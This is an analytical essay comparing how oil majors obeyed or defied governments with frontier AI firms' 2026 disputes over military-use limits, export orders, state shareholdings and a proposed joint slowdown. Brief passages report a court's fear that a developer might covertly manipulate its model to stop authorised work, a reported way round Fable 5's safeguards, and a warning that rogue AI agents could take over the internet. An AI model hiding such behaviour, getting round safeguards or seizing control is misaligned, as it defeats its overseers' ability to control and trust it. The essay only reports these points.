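Only one of those five involved a state-owned company. The meeting at Chequers is the best test of whether state ownership made companies obey, because Edward Heath made the same demand of BP and Shell on the same evening. The government owned nearly half of BP and none of Shell, and both companies refused. BP did then divert about three days' supply to Britain, and there is no record of Shell doing the same, so the government's stake may have secured that extra oil.

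The British government had given up much of the power its BP shares might have brought. In May 1973 a Treasury minister told Parliament that the government held 48.2 per cent of BP's ordinary stock, and that successive governments had abstained from interfering in the company's administration (Hansard (1973)). Five months later Heath wanted an exception to this policy. Britain's hold on Shell had come from the company's need for foreign currency, which the Dutch government could not fully meet after the Second World War. Kuiken reports that a 1946 agreement let Shell draw on British reserves, which gave the Treasury some control over how much the company could spend abroad.

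A larger public shareholding did not make BP more cooperative. In 1974 the Bank of England acquired another 17 per cent of the company from Burmah Oil as part of a rescue. The government hoped that BP would help its new state oil company in the North Sea. According to The Independent, BP's chairman, Sir David Steel, was determined not to cooperate until the government sold the Burmah shares.

Governments bought into oil companies because those companies had, or might get, important oil abroad. Foreign oil also made the companies vulnerable to host states, and a private company in the same position might have been no more obedient. Their disobedience therefore doesn't show that public ownership makes companies disobedient.

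### Clear orders

Whether a government gave a specific order predicts a company's obedience better than who owned the company. Conoco gave up its contract when the president banned such deals. Japanese importers largely ignored a request for restraint in November 1979, but in April 1980 they refused to pay a price that the trade ministry had specifically told them to reject. Shell and BP got their subsidiaries out of the Rhodesian trade within weeks of a plain complaint from the Foreign Secretary.

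The obvious exception is the British ban of 1965, the most formal instruction in the table, which had little force because ministers did not enforce it. They accepted an exchange of oil that defeated the ban's purpose, and they watched the wrong route. On 18 December 1973 a defence minister told the Commons that Britain was still fulfilling its duty to stop oil for Rhodesia from arriving at Beira (Hansard's *Commons Chamber* (1973)). By then Shell Mozambique had been supplying Rhodesia by another route for about two years.

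Ministers also chose when to give clear orders. Heath would not tell BP in writing which foreign customers should go short. Yet on 5 December 1973, six weeks after the Chequers meeting, one of his ministers instructed the oil companies to increase supplies so that power stations could save coal (Hansard (1973)). Sharing out oil within Britain was unlikely to anger an ally or an Arab government. Companies probably obeyed clear orders more often partly because governments put in writing only the orders they were willing to answer for and expected companies to follow.

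Washington could also influence companies' decisions without giving them orders. Rodman (1995), in *Sanctions at bay*, studied American sanctions against Nicaragua, Libya and South Africa in the 1980s. Washington could not persuade companies to put its preferences before their own, and it would not risk a quarrel with its allies by extending its controls to business under their jurisdiction. But it made companies see more risk in those countries, so the prudent business decision was also the one the diplomats wanted. The State Department's public remark about Chevron in Angola created much less risk, and Chevron stayed.

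### Exposure to seizure

Aramco and Conoco are at opposite extremes. Aramco, whose oilfields were all in Saudi Arabia, enforced a Saudi embargo against the United States, its owners' home country. Conoco had a large business in the United States and only a new contract in Iran, and it obeyed Washington.

However, exposure to the host state does not fully explain what Gulf did, because the company withheld taxes from a movement that controlled the area around its wells. South Africa also took no open action against Shell and BP when they complied in 1978, although the two companies had cited the danger of retaliation for a decade. Companies had to weigh the likelihood of a seizure and the size of their potential losses against what their home governments might do.

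Suppose a company has oilfields worth $1 billion in a host state. It thinks that obeying its home government would bring a 30 per cent chance of losing them, an expected cost of $300 million. If it refuses, it sees a 50 per cent chance of losing a tax advantage worth $200 million, an expected cost of $100 million, so it will refuse.

Now suppose the government issues a public written order. The company thinks it is 90 per cent likely to lose the tax advantage if it refuses, which raises the cost of refusing to $180 million. The host's ruler may also accept that the company had no choice. If that cuts the chance of seizure to 15 per cent, obeying costs $150 million and becomes the better option, although neither government has gained any new power. Sir Eric Drake of BP may have made a similar calculation when he asked Heath for a written order.

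An order from the home government could also make a seizure more likely, because a ruler might retaliate by taking the company's wells. Whether the order helps the company depends on if the ruler sees it as obeying reluctantly or as part of a hostile state. Gulf avoided the problem by saying it did not know whom to pay.

### What governments knew

Kobrin (2009) argues in *Sovereignty@Bay* that no single state has enough information to fully understand a multinational company, because each sees and controls only the part within its borders. Britain's dependence on BP and Shell is an extreme example. In a letter that Kuiken quotes, one official described Whitehall's prevailing assumption as "what is good for BP is by and large good enough for the UK".

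An auction in 1971 showed the British government how misleading the oil companies' advice could be. BP, Shell and others had long argued that taxes and rules in the North Sea must be light to attract investment. Ministers normally chose who got licences there, but that year the government auctioned fifteen blocks of seabed as an experiment. The 78 bids were far higher than officials had expected, and the highest totalled £37 million, including £21 million for a single block. Companies willing to pay this much did not need such light taxes and rules to invest.

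But dependence on a company for information does not reliably predict defiance. In 1973 American intelligence had warned of an embargo without Aramco's help, and Washington still could not stop the company from enforcing it. A government's ignorance had more effect on what it asked for and whether it could check that the company had complied. Clinton's officials needed no technical knowledge to see whether Conoco had given up its contract, but Heath's officials could not easily have told whether a company with tankers all over the world had given Britain its fair share.

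Disagreement within the government is a better predictor of whether a company complied. The government was divided in most of the episodes where a company refused or ignored a request, and more or less united in at least three of the five where the company complied. The political scientist William Norris came to a similar view in a study of how China controls the companies it uses for foreign policy. According to a book review published by LSE (2016), his five conditions are compatible goals, market structure, state unity, the state's relationship with the company, and the resources on each side. According to another review, by Zhang, he considers market structure and state unity the most important.

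Government unity clearly mattered to the oil companies, partly because a divided government could ask them for help while threatening them. In the early 1970s the same British officials were seeking BP's and Shell's cooperation on oil security and planning to tax them more heavily in the North Sea. The effect of market structure is harder to judge. Saudi Arabia benefited from having only four companies to police, but Washington could not risk punishing the same companies severely because it had nobody to replace them.

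### Five theories

Robert Gilpin, an American political scientist, thought that companies operate within an order that their home state's power upholds. President de Gaulle tried to drive American corporations out of the Common Market but failed because West Germany would not support him. *The Political Economy of International Relations* (Gilpin 1987) describes an implicit bargain in which West Germany protected American investment and the United States protected West Germany. In an earlier essay, Gilpin found little evidence that multinationals acting independently had much effect on international politics.

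The Suez crisis of 1956 fits Gilpin's theory. The United States had a near-monopoly of petroleum, and Gilpin counts its threat to cut off British and French supplies as a significant reason why they withdrew from Egypt. The theory fits 1973 less well, because American companies gave their own country no preference. Gilpin accepts that the embargo and the nationalisations around it made the companies subservient to states that had once seemed powerless. He could reply that American and British power in the Gulf had weakened by then, so the companies followed the states that had replaced it. But that would not explain 1943, when American power was growing fast and the owners of the Saudi concession still did not sell the American government a single share.

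The economist Raymond Vernon is often cited for the opposite view, that multinationals escape state control. His book *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) opens by describing sovereign states as "feeling naked". He later complained that people remembered the title better than the argument. In a short essay looking back on the book, also titled *Sovereignty at Bay*, Vernon (1993) advised authors to avoid a title that carries "only half the message". According to Kobrin, Vernon actually argued three things: governments do not want to lose the benefits that multinationals bring, a subsidiary cannot serve one country single-mindedly because it belongs to a worldwide company, and states use these companies to influence other states.

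The popular version of Vernon's argument fails where a state took a company's oilfields or, as with Conoco, made it give up a contract. Renwick (1981), in *The multinational corporation*, tested such claims against the oil industry and found that serious disputes nearly always ended in agreement, mostly because the companies gave way to states. Vernon's actual argument fits Rhodesia very well, since the South African subsidiaries operated under one government while their owners lived under another. But it does not predict which government a company will obey when the two give conflicting orders, and the oil cases differ mainly in which one the company obeyed.

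Another political scientist, Stephen Krasner, argued that states have their own aims, which do not simply reflect what business or any other group wants. In his account, American leaders put general foreign policy goals first, secure supplies of raw materials second, and low prices third. But power in the United States was so dispersed that private groups could often block them, especially when a policy needed action from companies or a vote in Congress. Companies were much less able to make the government use force on their behalf.

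Krasner's theory explains the 1940s well. The US government had its own reasons for wanting a share of Saudi oil, a pipeline and an agreement with Britain, and failed to get any of them. The theory explains Gulf less well, because Gulf was a private company that changed its conduct at the administration's request just as Congress was cutting off money for the same policy. It also explains little about Chequers. Heath had a parliamentary majority and his government owned nearly half of BP's shares, so he was hardly weak at home in Krasner's sense, and he was worried about his allies abroad. It can be hard to say what "the state" wanted. The Department of Justice wanted to prosecute the majors while the State Department wanted their help, and treating the winner's aims as the state's makes the state look more purposeful than it was.

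*Politics of oil*, a thesis on American policy from 1941 to 1954, concludes that the most important influence on foreign oil policy was "the overall hegemony of business in American society". The failed plans of the 1940s support both this view and Krasner's. But in October 1973 Nixon sent arms to Israel against the big oil companies' advice, and in 1995 Clinton blocked Conoco's contract.

Defenders of the theory can say that these decisions served business as a whole at the expense of a few firms. This may be true, but then hardly any outcome could count against the theory. Renwick makes a related objection to Marxist accounts of multinationals, which he thinks confuse economic strength with political power.

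Vernon also proposed the "obsolescing bargain", which describes how a company's bargaining power over the host state declines. Before a company drills, it can take its money elsewhere, so the host offers good terms. Once it has built wells and pipelines, it cannot move them, and the host can demand more. Abdelrehim and Toms note that many later case studies found companies keeping their bargaining power, and argue that a bargain can also collapse suddenly, as Anglo-Iranian's did in 1951.

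The obsolescing bargain explains why Iran's terms improved between 1901 and 1950, but not what happened next. Iran seized wells that British investors had been paying for since before the First World War, and then could hardly sell the oil. Libya won much better terms in 1970 from fields that were only about a decade old. The amount of spare oil elsewhere mattered more than the age of the investment. The theory also barely covers home governments, though it implies that they should lose influence over a company as the host gains it. The oil consultant Walter Levy expected this to happen quickly. In January 1973 he warned a British minister that Western companies might lose all their Middle Eastern concessions that year.

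### The missing cases

Fifteen episodes are too few to decide among five theories, particularly when the same few companies recur. BP's behaviour in 1973 was not independent of its experience in 1951, and Chevron inherited Gulf's wells in Angola. Several explanations also fit the same case. Conoco received a clear order from a united government, had little to lose in Iran and had much to lose at home, so we cannot tell from its obedience which of these mattered most.

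A more serious problem is that much of the evidence comes from inquiries held because something seemed to have gone wrong. Much of what is known about Rhodesia comes from an official inquiry, about Aramco from Senate hearings, and about Elf from a trial and a parliamentary investigation. A company that quietly does what an official asks in conversation may leave no record at all, and Japanese administrative guidance and the secret monthly meetings in London were well suited to such requests.

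We can't tell from the table how often oil companies obeyed, because nobody knows how many acts of obedience or refusal went unrecorded. Suppose companies obeyed ninety of a hundred government requests and refused ten. If one in ten acts of obedience left a record, and nine in ten refusals did, historians would find nine of each and think companies refused half the time instead of a tenth.

Counting more cases does not solve this. Kobrin cites Jack Behrman's study of sixteen disputes among Atlantic countries over multinationals. Twelve of them arose because the United States tried to apply its Trading with the Enemy Act abroad. Kobrin also cites David Leyton-Brown, who found that most of 61 conflicts in Canada, Britain and France involved the reach of one country's law into another. But Leyton-Brown counted public conflicts, so he would have missed any that companies and officials settled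 in private.

The opposite bias is also possible, because officials had consented to some apparent defiance. Without the inquiry into Rhodesia, the exchange of oil with Total might look like simple sanctions-breaking, even though a minister had accepted it.

Comparing the same companies at two dates avoids some of these problems. Shell and BP had much the same South African property to lose before and after the Foreign Secretary complained in 1978, but their subsidiaries left the Rhodesian trade only after the complaint. The two Japanese episodes also involved many of the same buyers and the same ministry, but the oil market had weakened between November and April, so the buyers had much less to lose by obeying in April.

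## How far frontier AI firms resemble the oil majors

An oil major usually had its owners in one country and its best assets in another, so two governments could do it serious harm. The leading American AI developers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, do most of their frontier work in the United States, though Google also has a large laboratory in London. The US government is both their home government and the one best placed to seize their assets. Aramco could tell Americans that King Faisal would take its wells if it disobeyed him, but no foreign ruler has that kind of power over these AI firms.

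### Where the assets are

A frontier firm's most valuable assets are its researchers, its data centres and its model weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model behaves. When a government took an oilfield, it gained the oil and the company lost it. Weights are a computer file, so if a foreign government copied them, the company would still have its model but would face a new rival.

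The home government could order the company to hand over a copy of its model's weights, or to stop selling access. But weights lose their value as better models appear, and a government that wanted the next model would need the researchers, who can resign. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that a nationalised Chinese laboratory could fall behind if its best people left, even with privileged access to the state's computers. The argument applies at least as well to the United States.

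Data centres are more like oil wells because a company cannot move them. In January 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati investment fund MGX announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion by 2029 on data centres across the United States.

Some of what the firms need does come from abroad, including the work of people in poorer countries who label images and rank translations for training. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) reports that Scale AI, whose platform Google and Meta have used, paid $21.55 an hour for work in German and $1.43 for work in Telugu, an Indian language. Scale also shut whole countries out of its platform overnight without explanation. No oil company could have left a host state so easily, and the workers' governments had nothing of Scale's to seize.

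Frontier AI firms depend more heavily on Taiwan, whose factories make most of the advanced chips. But they do not own those factories, and a war there would hurt all of them at once.

### Data centres abroad

Frontier AI firms resemble the oil majors more closely when they build overseas. In 2025 OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, with Stargate sites in Norway and the United Arab Emirates. The planned campus in Abu Dhabi would draw five gigawatts of power, more than any other AI site outside the United States.

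The Emirati government could cut off the power to such a data centre or take it over. A takeover would give it working chips, and perhaps a copy of any model the company ran there. But chips become outdated within a few years, and the best replacements come from NVIDIA, an American company whose exports Washington can restrict, as it already does for China. A state that hosts a data centre therefore gains less from Vernon's obsolescing bargain than a state with oil wells did.

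The damage from a seizure would depend on how much the company had built in the Gulf. If it had ten gigawatts of capacity, one of them there, it would lose a tenth of its computing power, whereas Aramco would have lost everything. If five were there, the ruler's threats would begin to resemble Faisal's. The damage would also depend on what the company used the site for. If it only answered customers' queries there, it would lose sales, but if it trained its next model there, it could lose its lead over its rivals.

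For now, foreign governments have more power over AI firms by controlling access to their markets than by hosting the firms' operations. The European Union can fine large online platforms up to 6 per cent of their annual turnover, and Russia banned Facebook and Instagram in 2022. A company that loses a market in this way keeps everything it uses to make its product.

### Sovereignty for sale

Yew and colleagues find that the sale of "sovereign AI" more closely resembles oil concessions. NVIDIA uses the term for a nation's capacity to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data and workforce, and is working with more than ten governments to provide it. The researchers compared NVIDIA's blog posts on sovereign AI from 2019 to 2025, and material from cloud and model companies, with histories of oil in the Middle East.

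Frontier AI firms resemble the oil majors partly in their language. Aramco spoke of an Arabian-American partnership and hired historians and political scientists to present the company as the king's helper in building a nation. NVIDIA also talks of partnership and national leadership.

Yew and colleagues also compare how cloud and oil companies keep control. American cloud companies offer European customers encryption and a promise to keep data inside Europe. But a cloud company can still cut a customer off, as Microsoft did to an Israeli military unit in 2025, and American law can require it to hand data to the US government. The paper likens the encryption and the data promise to Anglo-Iranian's royalty formulas, which turned disputes about who should control the oil into disputes about arithmetic.

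Training programmes are another parallel. Oil companies taught local people to run their machinery but did most of their research elsewhere, so host states still depended on foreign experts even after nationalisation. NVIDIA says it has trained more than 100,000 AI developers in India. Yew and colleagues would judge such programmes by how much of the training would still be useful with another supplier's products. They point out that Aramco, now Saudi-owned, scores its own suppliers on local training, research and salaries.

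The paper acknowledges that the analogy is imperfect. Oil companies paid host states for a resource the states already had, while AI companies offer to supply the resource. Oil can also be extracted only where it lies, but AI companies present their product as something any country can develop. The paper argues that AI companies can still extract data, electricity and cheap labour.

This argument is convincing about dependence but less so about bargaining power. Ibn Saud could tax every barrel that left his country, whereas a government that buys a sovereign data centre is a customer whose main threat is to buy from someone else. The evidence also comes largely from promotional material, which shows what the companies promise but not how much control their contracts give the buyer.

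### Changing supplier

According to Yew and colleagues, Amazon, Microsoft and Google control two thirds of the world's cloud computing market. This is a little less than the seven majors' share of oil production outside North America and the communist countries in the 1960s. NVIDIA dominates AI chips. There is more choice among developers, since at least five American companies have agreed to let the government evaluate their models.

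How easily a customer can switch depends on what it has bought. A business that uses a model over the internet can move to another company's model, although it may have to rewrite its software and check the answers again. A ministry that has put a model into classified systems would presumably need longer. A country that has built its own data centre around NVIDIA's tools is in a harder position. A commercial licence for the tools starts at $4,500 a year per chip, or $45 million a year for 10,000 chips, and the country would have to replace much of its equipment to switch.

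Customers also have a protection against embargoes that oil importers never had. Several Chinese developers publish their model weights, and anyone who has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever the developer or its government later decides. The Cairo Review argues that American restrictions make these models more attractive abroad, because buyers cannot be sure that Washington will let them keep using American ones. A downloaded model still needs chips to run on, however, and will fall behind newer models.

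### What Washington can withhold

*The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) lists ways states and AI companies can help or hurt each other. A state can withhold chips, computing power, electricity or access to foreign markets. The Cairo Review adds permits and government contracts. Electricity may become more important, since forecasters expect data centres' worldwide demand to more than double by 2030, to about 945 terawatt-hours a year.

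In June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's latest models, and it removed them on 1 July (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The American government could thus restrict a company's foreign business without touching its property or asking another state for help, a power Edward Heath did not have over BP's oil in Kuwait.

The companies can threaten to move abroad, which Singh and Reuel count among their main defences against regulation. That threat is more credible from a small team of researchers than from a firm with billions of dollars of data centres in Texas. The government's need for their products protects the companies better. In June 2026 there were reports that the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, was using Anthropic's Mythos model to find weaknesses in Chinese networks. If Washington crippled Anthropic, it might lose that help.

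Harold Ickes faced much the same problem with Aramco in 1943, but he had no other company in Saudi Arabia to turn to. An American official today can punish one AI developer and buy from another, if the second has a model of similar quality and is willing to do the work. The government would find it much harder to replace NVIDIA.

Singh and Reuel sort all these dealings into four kinds, according to whether a state strengthens or weakens a company, or a company strengthens or weakens a state. They give a case of each:

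- President Trump strengthened American firms by removing rules and backing Stargate.
- The European Union weakened the firms' power through regulation.
- DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, strengthened its government by censoring political topics and by becoming a source of national pride.
- Meta weakened governments when Russian operatives used its platforms to reach American voters, and when Russians used them to get round their own state's media.

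The scheme usefully corrects accounts that treat states and companies as natural enemies, but it sorts actions by their effects. In the oil cases, the harder question was whether a company acted because a government had told it to. DeepSeek censors itself because Chinese law requires it to, but it could have become a source of national pride without any instruction. Singh and Reuel put the censorship and the national pride in the same category, and admit that it is hard to tell whether a company undermines a state on purpose. Their categories also pair one company with one state. Aramco's conduct in 1973 would fall into two categories because it strengthened Saudi Arabia at the expense of the United States.

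### What officials know

American officials depend on AI firms for technical knowledge, much as British officials once depended on BP and Shell. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it would not disclose the model's size, its training data or the computing power used to train it. That year President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers of powerful models report their safety-test results and large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order in 2025.

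The government now relies mostly on voluntary testing. OpenAI and Anthropic, and later Google, Microsoft and xAI, agreed to evaluations by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. An executive order of June 2026 rejected compulsory licensing but invited developers to give the government thirty days' access to new models for classified tests before release. The Cairo Review reports that several AI executives now think the government expects them to provide this access, even though the order makes it voluntary.

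Officials can test a model themselves, a kind of check that Heath's officials never had on BP. But a test shows only what the model can do at the time, not what the company is training next or which customers it will serve first if computing power runs short. The government also needs the companies' help to use the models, and Anthropic has placed some of its engineers inside the National Security Agency.

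Officials can at least get information from competing sources. In 2026 Amazon's cloud business reportedly warned them that users might be able to bypass the safeguards on Fable 5, a public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5. Anthropic said the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. BP and Shell seldom contradicted each other so openly in front of ministers. The government still needed its own experts to judge well between the two companies' claims.

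### Chinese firms and European champions

China has stronger tools than the United States for directing private AI firms. A Cairo Review article lists model registration, control over computing power, state purchases and administrative guidance, the kind of informal request that Japan's trade ministry made to oil importers. The article calls this "state steering" and argues that Beijing has little reason to seize companies it can already direct, particularly since their success depends on private talent and competition.

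It also finds no evidence that Chinese AI laboratories are deeply involved in the country's military industry. Singh and Reuel, however, describe surveillance systems that use DeepSeek's technology and report to the security services and the military. Both could be right, because DeepSeek publishes its weights, so an army can use them without the company's help.

In Europe, the obvious candidate for a national champion is the French developer Mistral. At a Paris summit in 2025, President Macron called technological sovereignty a strategic imperative. CFP gave France its own oil, but a French AI firm that trains its models on NVIDIA's chips relies on a supplier that Washington can restrain.

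### Proposals for state shares

Britain bought into Anglo-Persian to secure fuel for its navy. In the United States in 2026, much of the debate over shares in AI firms has been about who should get the money. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* describes OpenAI's proposal to give the government 5 per cent of its stock, worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation of $852 billion. Under the proposal, other leading American developers would do the same, and the shares would go into a fund modelled on Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from the state's oil wealth.

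The talks were still very preliminary in early July, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). Trump's advisers disagreed about where any shares should go. Semafor reported that the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, favoured putting them into savings accounts for children, while the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, preferred a sovereign wealth fund.

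Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to have control as well as money. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* describes a bill that would take half the stock of the largest AI companies as a one-time tax. A 5 per cent dividend on $7 trillion would be $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American. Seven commissioners would use the voting shares to block decisions they thought harmful.

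With exactly half the votes, the commissioners could defeat a shareholders' resolution but could not pass one if all the other shareholders opposed it. The government's directors at Anglo-Persian had much the same limits. The bill would also give the government seats on the companies' boards. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* notes that companies might challenge the bill as unconstitutional, and Roll Call (2026) described it as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

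Both plans would give the government a financial interest in decisions it might have to make on safety grounds. If delaying a model cut OpenAI's value by 2 per cent, or about $17 billion, a government with 5 per cent of the stock would lose about $850 million, and one with half the stock would lose about $8.5 billion. The British government had a similar conflict of interest over Anglo-Iranian's profits in 1950. *An End to AI Competition?*, from the American Action Forum, a think tank that opposes the Sanders bill, also warns that government seats on company boards would create perverse incentives.

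Shares may not bring much control either. When the U.S. government took a stake in the chipmaker Intel, it dropped the profit-sharing and repayment conditions on an earlier $2.2 billion grant, according to Fortune (2026). U.S. Steel instead gave the government a "golden share", a special right to veto plant closures and certain other decisions, much like the one France kept over Elf's companies in Gabon and Congo. An AI firm could likewise give the government a veto over decisions such as moving its model weights abroad, without sharing any profits. But Washington already has some of this power through export law, and it held no shares in Anthropic when it restricted the company's exports in June.

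## Frontier AI firms in disputes and negotiations in 2026

In February 2026 the US government demanded that Anthropic drop two limits on how the military could use its Claude models, and Anthropic refused. In June the government restricted the company's exports, and Anthropic obeyed the order. In September the heads of the leading American developers said publicly that AI development should slow down, and President Trump opposed them. These disputes are the nearest AI equivalents to the oil cases, though they are only months old and the one over military use is still in court.

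### Two limits on military use

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense (the administration calls him the Secretary of War), told the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the new wording. Anthropic refused on 26 February, according to the court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

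The next day Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. MeriTalk reports that Hegseth then declared the company a "supply chain risk", meaning a supplier whose products could endanger the department's systems. On 6 March the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 2 September.

Hegseth had used two laws to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, so the company had to fight in two courts, as it explained in a legal brief (Anthropic, 2026). In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked one of the designations on 26 March. She found that the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for criticising it in the press, which she called "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation" (NTD, *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*). The government appealed a week later. On 28 August the California court ruled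 for Anthropic again and found that its products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). Axios expected another appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

The federal appeals court in Washington, which was reviewing the other designation, declined on 8 April to suspend it, although the court thought Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026)). On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and can bar contractors from using it for defence work.

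On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence that they are hostile (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had apparently not answered by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Since 2018 the full court has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive.

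The judges disagreed about what Anthropic's refusal showed. Lin saw no evidence that a company insisting on limits might later sabotage its product. In the Washington ruling, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from doing authorised work (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic had stated its limits openly and accepted losing the business, which is poor evidence that it would secretly disable a model. But the Pentagon cannot easily inspect a model for hidden behaviour, and a company that refuses openly may still act in secret. BP refused Edward Heath at Chequers and then quietly diverted oil, though this helped the government.

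Anthropic did not give in to Hegseth, although the oil cases suggested it might, since his demand was specific, came with a deadline, and had the support of both the president and the Pentagon. He was asking for a contract term, and the law let Anthropic refuse. The nearest oil case is from 1943, when Chevron and Texaco declined to let Harold Ickes buy into the Saudi concession. Anthropic could also challenge its punishment in court, which none of the oil companies in the fifteen episodes did when its home government pressed it.

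At a hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer said that if the model did not meet the government's needs, the government could choose not to buy it (Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)). The supply-risk designation went much further, because it also affected what Anthropic could sell to other defence contractors. When Ickes cancelled Aramco's refinery, the Secretary of State rebuked him for damaging American interests in Saudi Arabia. Hegseth faced a similar problem, because the National Security Agency, part of his own department, was reportedly still using Mythos in June. The 180 days had not yet run out, so the agency may have been planning to stop, but if it was not, the Pentagon was relying on a company it had declared a risk.

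### The Fable 5 order

On 10 June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for stronger AI laws that would let the government block dangerous AI systems and make developers test for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). Two days later, the Commerce Department used a power it believed it already had and ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees (ClearanceJobs, 2026). The same day, Anthropic shut off both models for every customer.

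The government was acting on the suspected weakness in Fable 5's safeguards, which were meant to limit the model's help with some cybersecurity tasks, such as finding software flaws. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

After the Commerce Department decided that foreigners should lose access to the models, Anthropic cut off Americans too. The company said it did this to ensure compliance, and it probably had no quick way to check every user's nationality. In 1973 Aramco had to certify where every barrel of Saudi oil went, but it was tracking tankers, which were far fewer than the users of an AI model.

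Officials later said they had telephoned Amodei before issuing the order. They complained that he had explained why he saw no need to withdraw Fable 5, when they wanted him to take the problem seriously. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says the letter came without warning. Both accounts could be true if nobody told Amodei that an order would follow. In that case, Anthropic resisted an informal request but obeyed a formal order the day it arrived.

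The order may not have been lawful. Export controls restrict sending goods and technology to foreigners, but a customer who types a question into Fable 5 receives only an answer, and the model stays on computers that Anthropic controls. Whether that counts as an export is unsettled. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that the government did not publish its letter. Outsiders could read it only after Bloomberg obtained it four days later. Anthropic sent people to Washington to negotiate without waiting for a court to settle the question, and the department lifted the controls on 1 July, nineteen days after imposing them.

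Anthropic thus refused the administration's demand in February and obeyed its order in June. The most obvious explanation is that the June order was legally binding. Conoco also gave up its Iranian contract in 1995 when a president banned it, and like Anthropic, it had most of its business to lose in the United States. But both decisions also fit Anthropic's stated views. In February the government asked it to abandon limits it had publicly defended, and in June the government blocked a model on safety grounds, two days after Amodei had said governments should be able to do that. The two episodes cannot show whether Anthropic would obey a legal order it thought was wrong.

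### Slowing down together

Each AI developer has reason to fear slowing down alone. Suppose two rivals each make $10 billion a year while they race. If both slow down, each makes $9 billion but avoids accidents that would have cost it $3 billion on average, for a total benefit of $12 billion. If only one slows down, the accidents still happen, and the slower company makes $5 billion while the faster one makes $13 billion. Each company does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and end up with $10 billion instead of $12 billion. They could do better by agreeing to slow down, but competitors who agree to restrain their output risk breaking antitrust law.

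By the summer of 2026, many people at the companies wanted a way to slow AI development. Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same, according to Lawfare. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, published a statement asking the government to help build the means of slowing development if necessary (Fortune (2026)). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the statement as a call for Washington to back an international framework.

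On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which warned that rogue AI agents might take over the whole internet in as little as six months. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, who heads xAI's parent company, SpaceX, wrote an hour later that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at lunchtime, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in the evening. None of them said how much slower the companies should go. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, people would know their call for a slowdown was a bid to capture the regulators.

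Amodei thought the companies needed legal protection to talk to one another, and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", in which officials would not have to take part. Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety rules but said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or new laws before starting work (Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They may disagree less than it seems, since Amodei was asking for protection for discussions between competitors, while OpenAI can delay its own models without anyone's permission.

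Six days later four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies in California, on behalf of all paying subscribers in the country. They argued that the companies had made an illegal agreement to slow down, which would leave subscribers with less for their money. They did not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

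Their main evidence was the public statements of 12 September and the employees' statement in July. This evidence seems weak. Amodei published an essay and three other executives endorsed it, but they announced no joint limits, dates or penalties, and it is hard to see what they had promised one another. The case would be stronger if the companies had also worked out the details in private, in the kind of conversation Amodei wanted a waiver to cover.

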